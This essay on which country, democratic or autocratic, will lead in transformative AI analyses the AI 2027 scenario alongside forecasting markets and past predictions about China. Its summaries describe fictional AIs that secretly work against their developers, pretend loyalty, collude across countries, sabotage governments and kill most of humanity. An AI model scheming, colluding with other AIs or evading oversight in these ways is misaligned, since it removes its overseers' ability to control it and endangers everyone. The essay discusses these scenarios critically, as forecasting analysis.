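The leading company in *AI 2027* is American. The scenario calls it OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company, and puts its rivals three to nine months behind. Its Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is also a stand-in, since the scenario names DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba as companies with strong projects. Other countries have little influence. Russian spies try to steal OpenBrain's best model and fail. European leaders demand a pause and later call for their own AI project, but they lack the capabilities for one. Britain learns nothing about the most powerful models, because OpenBrain promised to share them before deployment and then decided that internal use didn't count as deployment.

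This is a reasonable choice of competitors, given that no democracy except the United States has a company pursuing frontier AI by itself. But it means that "the democracies" are one company and one government from the start, so the story can't show whether a coalition like Amodei's would behave differently. The research organisation RAND instead varied how centralised the development of AGI is across eight published scenarios, and then considered whether the result in each is good or bad for the United States.

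Kokotajlo and his co-authors attribute the American lead to compute. In their scenario, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, from smuggled chips, older chips and domestic chips about three years behind the best. Its models are about six months behind the best American ones. The Chinese government then starts to merge the country's laboratories into one project, with a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. By August 2027, China's share has still fallen to 10 percent, while American companies have 70 percent, including OpenBrain's 20.

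In the AI 2027 scenario, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model, in February 2027. Using an insider's login, they copy about 4 percent of the file from each of some 25 servers in under two hours. The theft keeps China close behind. In August, China's DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and moving at half its speed, mainly because it has fewer chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls this near-parity.

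In this story, a two-month lead in August 2027 is worth more than a six-month lead in early 2026, because AI speeds up research much more by then. In early 2026 AI makes OpenBrain's research on algorithms 1.5 times as fast, so six months produce what used to take nine. By August 2027 AI makes it 25 times as fast, so two months produce what used to take more than four years. The story depends heavily on how much AI speeds up research. If the true figure were 3 instead of 25, two months would produce only what used to take six, and neither government would have much reason to panic.

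In its tests, CAISI found a gap of six to eight months, close to the forecast for mid-2026 written more than a year earlier. But the forecast also had Beijing merging its AI companies into a single project, which has not happened.

### Who holds power in the two endings

AI 2027 splits into two endings in October 2027. Researchers at OpenBrain want to stop using its newest system, Agent-4, because they have found signs that it is secretly working against them. Executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, their Chinese rival, is only two months behind. A committee of company managers and government officials has to decide. The executives' argument would be much weaker if the scenario gave the United States a one-year lead, so an assumption about China helps determine whether Americans keep control of their own AI.

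In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee carries on. China's leader, frightened by the evidence that such systems can't be trusted, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. Most Americans want to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees. The American and Chinese AIs later make a secret deal and design a common successor, which kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. By then the United States has won the race against the wishes of most of its voters, and no human benefits.

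In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers shut down Agent-4 and build systems whose reasoning they can read, but OpenBrain loses its lead in the process. To regain it, the president uses the Defense Production Act to transfer computing power to OpenBrain from five other American companies, whose leaders agree in return for a place in the project. OpenBrain then has half of the world's AI compute, five times as much as China, and slowly pulls ahead again.

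China's government falls because its own AI, DeepCent-2, only pretends to serve it. In 2028, DeepCent-2 secretly agrees to betray China to the American AI in exchange for a share of the resources in space. China's leaders sign a peace treaty with the United States without knowing about this deal. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread through China, and AI systems sabotage the party's attempts to suppress them. Drones help carry out a bloodless coup, which is followed by democratic elections. Similar changes happen in other countries, and most of the world joins a government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control.

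This outcome looks a lot like Amodei's "eternal 1991", but free institutions do little to bring it about. The United States wins because it has more chips and because its AI obeys its makers while China's doesn't. The AIs on both sides planned the coup for years, so a Chinese citizen could fairly say that a foreign power created the new democracy.

It is also unclear whether the United States stays democratic. A committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president, controls the AI. The committee lets both parties use AI equally in the 2028 election, and the vice president wins. His opponent argues that Congress should control the AI, but voters mostly accept the reply that Congress is too slow. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that this arrangement can't last, and that the committee must eventually either give up its power or use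 AI to end democracy. They find both outcomes plausible.

| Condition | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | An American company is first | An American company is first |
| Lead | Two to three months | Lost in late 2027, then regained with more compute |
| Control | Fails | Holds in the United States, fails in China |
| Accountability | No human is in charge | Undecided |

The Communist Party doesn't win in either ending, and the two countries never reach a lasting balance in which both control their AI. But the story doesn't predict a democratic victory. The team wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible, and says the slowdown ending is optimistic about how easily researchers could make AI safe.

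The team has since added several notes about timing. In July 2025 they moved their median forecast for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers 1.5 years later, while treating 2027 as a serious possibility. In November they explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year, not their median. A December note gives Eli Lifland's median at publication as 2030. None of these notes changes who wins, but a delay could, because each extra year would give China more time to build its own chips, and the shares of compute for 2027 may be a poor guide to 2032.

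### What forecasters and experts expect

Forecasting sites seldom ask directly which country will build general AI first, and Metaculus, one of the largest, doesn't seem to have such a question. One reason may be that the result would be hard to judge. Participants in a University of Pennsylvania workshop found the "AGI race" ill-defined and the theories of how anyone would win it unclear (Henry and Shattuck, 2025, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*).

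In late October 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave an 87 percent chance that the group that builds the first AGI would be part of a for-profit company, and an 11 percent chance that it would be part of a government project. Only about a hundred people answered each question. If the forecasters are right, "the United States wins" will at first mean that an American company has won, and laws or a struggle will then decide whether the president or the voters have any say over it.

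In Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), an early group of 61 forecasters gave Google's parent company Alphabet a 34.6 percent chance, OpenAI 21.2 percent and Anthropic 18.2 percent. That left 26 percent for all other developers, including Meta, xAI and every Chinese company, so these forecasters gave China at most about a one-in-four chance. The Information found that Google DeepMind was also the favourite in two markets on Manifold, where people bet play money.

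People who bet real money have mostly bet on rankings from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. Fortune (2026) reports that China has nearly closed the gap there. Solflare's *Will a Chinese AI model be #1 this year?* lists a contract from the prediction market Kalshi that pays out if a Chinese model is alone at the top at any time before 2027. In early June 2026, its price implied a 12 percent chance. Polymarket's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* stood at 8 percent in May. The lower figure makes sense because a model must be first on one particular day. Robinhood's *Will a Chinese AI model reach #1 this year?* showed a price of 2 cents on the dollar for the 2025 version.

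A high Arena score means that people like a model's answers, which is a long way from AGI. Which country leads also depends on the ranking. Futurism quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index as saying that American and Chinese models had traded places at the top several times since early 2025, but no Chinese model has led Epoch AI's index. State of AI predicts that a Chinese laboratory will take first place on a major leaderboard, which could happen without China building AGI first.

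The closest thing to a question about countries is a Manifold market, *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?*, on which country AI will transform first. The winner is the first country whose economy grows at an annual rate of more than 30 percent for at least one quarter. In November 2025, traders gave the United States a 38 percent chance and China 22 percent. That gap is much smaller than the one over rankings, perhaps because China is good at building factories. But only 24 people had traded, so these odds are weak evidence.

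Even a question about countries could produce a misleading answer. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether any government would declare by the end of July 2026 that its country had achieved AGI. Announcing "superintelligence" instead wouldn't count, so the answer could be "no" even if the US made such an announcement using that word, which is Trump's preferred name for AI.

The Council on Foreign Relations asked more than 350 experts how concentrated AI would be in 2035 (*How experts think AI will change the global balance of power*). Forty-six percent expected a few actors to keep the ability to build frontier AI, and 54 percent expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. If the majority is right, who builds frontier AI first may matter for only a few years.

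People sometimes give numbers, but these can be hard to interpret. The forum post *Assessing China's importance as an AI superpower* described the United States as "much more likely" to create transformative AI before China, and put 70 percent after the statement. A commenter pointed out that this could mean a 70 percent chance that the United States would be first, or 70 percent confidence that it was much more likely to be first. The author agreed.

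Chinese experts don't seem to expect an easy victory either. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that Chinese technology leaders were playing down hopes of overtaking the United States. Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would leapfrog OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at 20 percent or less. In a survey of investors reported by Funds Society, 56 percent expected the United States and China to lead jointly, about a third expected the United States to stay ahead, and 2 percent expected China to overtake it.

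All these estimates depend on when AGI arrives. The median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system is November 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a demanding definition of AGI and gives a median of 2050 among experts who assume that it arrives this century. A seven-month lead in 2026 is decent evidence about who will lead in 2030 but very poor evidence about 2050. A country's position can change greatly in 24 years, and China had hardly any AI industry in 2002.

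### Earlier predictions about China

In March 2014 the Harvard Business Review published "Why China Can't Innovate" by Regina Abrami, William Kirby and Warren McFarlan. They blamed the political system in which schools, universities and companies had to operate, rather than any lack of talent among Chinese people, so their prediction is a direct test of the idea that autocracy holds back invention. The Communist Party tightened its control over the next decade, but Chinese companies still came within months of the frontier in AI. The title was wrong, at least for AI, though the article itself was more careful.

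Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China who now invests in Chinese companies, made the opposite mistake in *AI Superpowers* (2018). He thought that the main discoveries in AI had already happened, and that data, determined entrepreneurs and government support would now matter more. He expected China's advantage in technologies such as facial recognition to grow from 60–40 to 80–20 within five years, and the American advantage in self-driving cars and similar machines to shrink from 90–10 to nothing. Chinese companies did very well in facial recognition, but the biggest development of those five years was the large language model, which came out of new research in America and didn't fit any of his categories.

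In June 2023 Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in Foreign Affairs that American politicians shouldn't reject AI regulation for fear of China. Their article, "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess", put Chinese language models at least two or three years behind. They were right that China would remain behind and short of chips, but they overestimated the gap, which hasn't exceeded 14 months since 2023 on Epoch AI's index.

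When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many people drew the opposite conclusion. Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day as investors wondered whether AI still needed so many chips. R1 came impressively soon after OpenAI's first reasoning model, but American companies moved ahead again within months. Demand for chips kept growing, and by October Nvidia was worth $5 trillion.

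In November 2025 Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race because it had cheaper energy and fewer rules. Within hours he said more mildly that China was "nanoseconds behind" and that America needed to win. A year later the best Chinese models are still months behind, but his forecast could still prove right because he gave no date. He was also lobbying to sell more chips to China, so the forecast is weak evidence of what he really expected.

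Some of these forecasts underestimated China and others overestimated it, so they don't show that experts consistently do either. They are also famous partly because they were bold, and more cautious predictions would probably have been more accurate. Someone who had assumed since 2023 that Chinese models would trail by roughly six months to a year would have been right most of the time. That assumption doesn't help predict who would win if AI began to improve itself, because nobody has yet seen how a follower does in that situation.

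### Putting numbers on the four conditions

Forecasts of who will build transformative AI first are easy to mistake for forecasts of whether democracy wins. An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose there is an 85 percent chance that a democracy builds transformative AI first. If it does, there is a 60 percent chance that its lead is large enough to matter. If the lead matters, there is a 70 percent chance that people keep control of the AI, and if they do, a 70 percent chance that the winning state remains an accountable liberal democracy. The chance of all four is 0.85 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 25 percent.

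| Illustrative case | Arrival | Lead | Control | Accountability | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| A democracy is more likely to be first | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| A democracy is certain to be first | 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.29 |
| Institutions are stronger | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| A democracy hurries and takes less care | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.24 |

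Even if a democracy were certain to be first, the total would rise by only about four percentage points. Making accountability much more likely raises the total more, partly because the table increases accountability by 20 points and arrival by only 10. With a 10-point increase in each case, the total would be 29 percent for accountability and 28 percent for arrival. The last row matters most for policy. If hurrying raises the chance of arriving first from 85 to 95 percent but lowers the chance of keeping control from 70 to 60 percent, a democratic victory becomes slightly less likely.

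The other 75 percent includes outcomes that would not be disasters. Several countries might have similar AI and none dominate, which would fail the second condition but might suit most people well. Governments might agree not to build superintelligence and use safer tools instead. China might be first and find that it can't impose its will on anyone. The United States might stop being a liberal democracy for some years and then recover. The 25 percent also includes some bad outcomes, since a democracy that wins could answer to its own voters and still treat foreigners badly.

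People can disagree about every number here. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that asked about democratic backsliding in the ten largest economies, which bears on the fourth condition. It would help if forecasters also estimated the conditions together, because readers can't tell from separate estimates whether winning faster makes control or accountability less likely.

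### How a forecast can change the outcome

A forecast of democratic victory can make that victory less likely. A government that thinks autocracies can't innovate has little reason to protect its laboratories from spies or to train more engineers. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain starts with the security of an ordinary fast-growing technology company, and stricter rules come just too late to prevent the theft of Agent-2.

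But many people don't expect democracies to win. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked American adults in June which country was more advanced in AI, more than a third named China, according to Seth and Quaggin's *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*. *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (South China Morning Post, 2026) describes a poll that found the same belief among many people in countries allied with the United States. Tests of the models don't support this belief, but if those countries' governments shared it, they might build their public services on Chinese AI, which would help China win customers it might not otherwise have had.

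Alarm can also cause the race people fear. In August 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the resulting "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961 the estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers, but Kennedy's government still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, which gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to build more of its own.

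Something similar could happen with AI. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, said that China was racing towards AGI, but the commission's report contained little evidence for this. CNAS (2026) advises the United States to run an exercise to test when it might intervene to stop China developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Planning for losing is sensible, but Chinese officials can read such advice too, and it gives them a reason to hurry and to keep their work secret.

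The reception of *AI 2027* shows how little control writers have over what readers take from a forecast. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. In the story, officials who reason this way give control to an AI that kills them. Vance may well have held this view before he read the scenario. In China, many of the first articles and videos about the scenario left out the race between the two countries and discussed only the technology.

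These effects also make forecasts harder to judge afterwards. If American companies protect their models well enough to prevent any theft in 2027, Kokotajlo and his co-authors will have been wrong about the theft, possibly because people who could improve security believed their forecast and acted on it.
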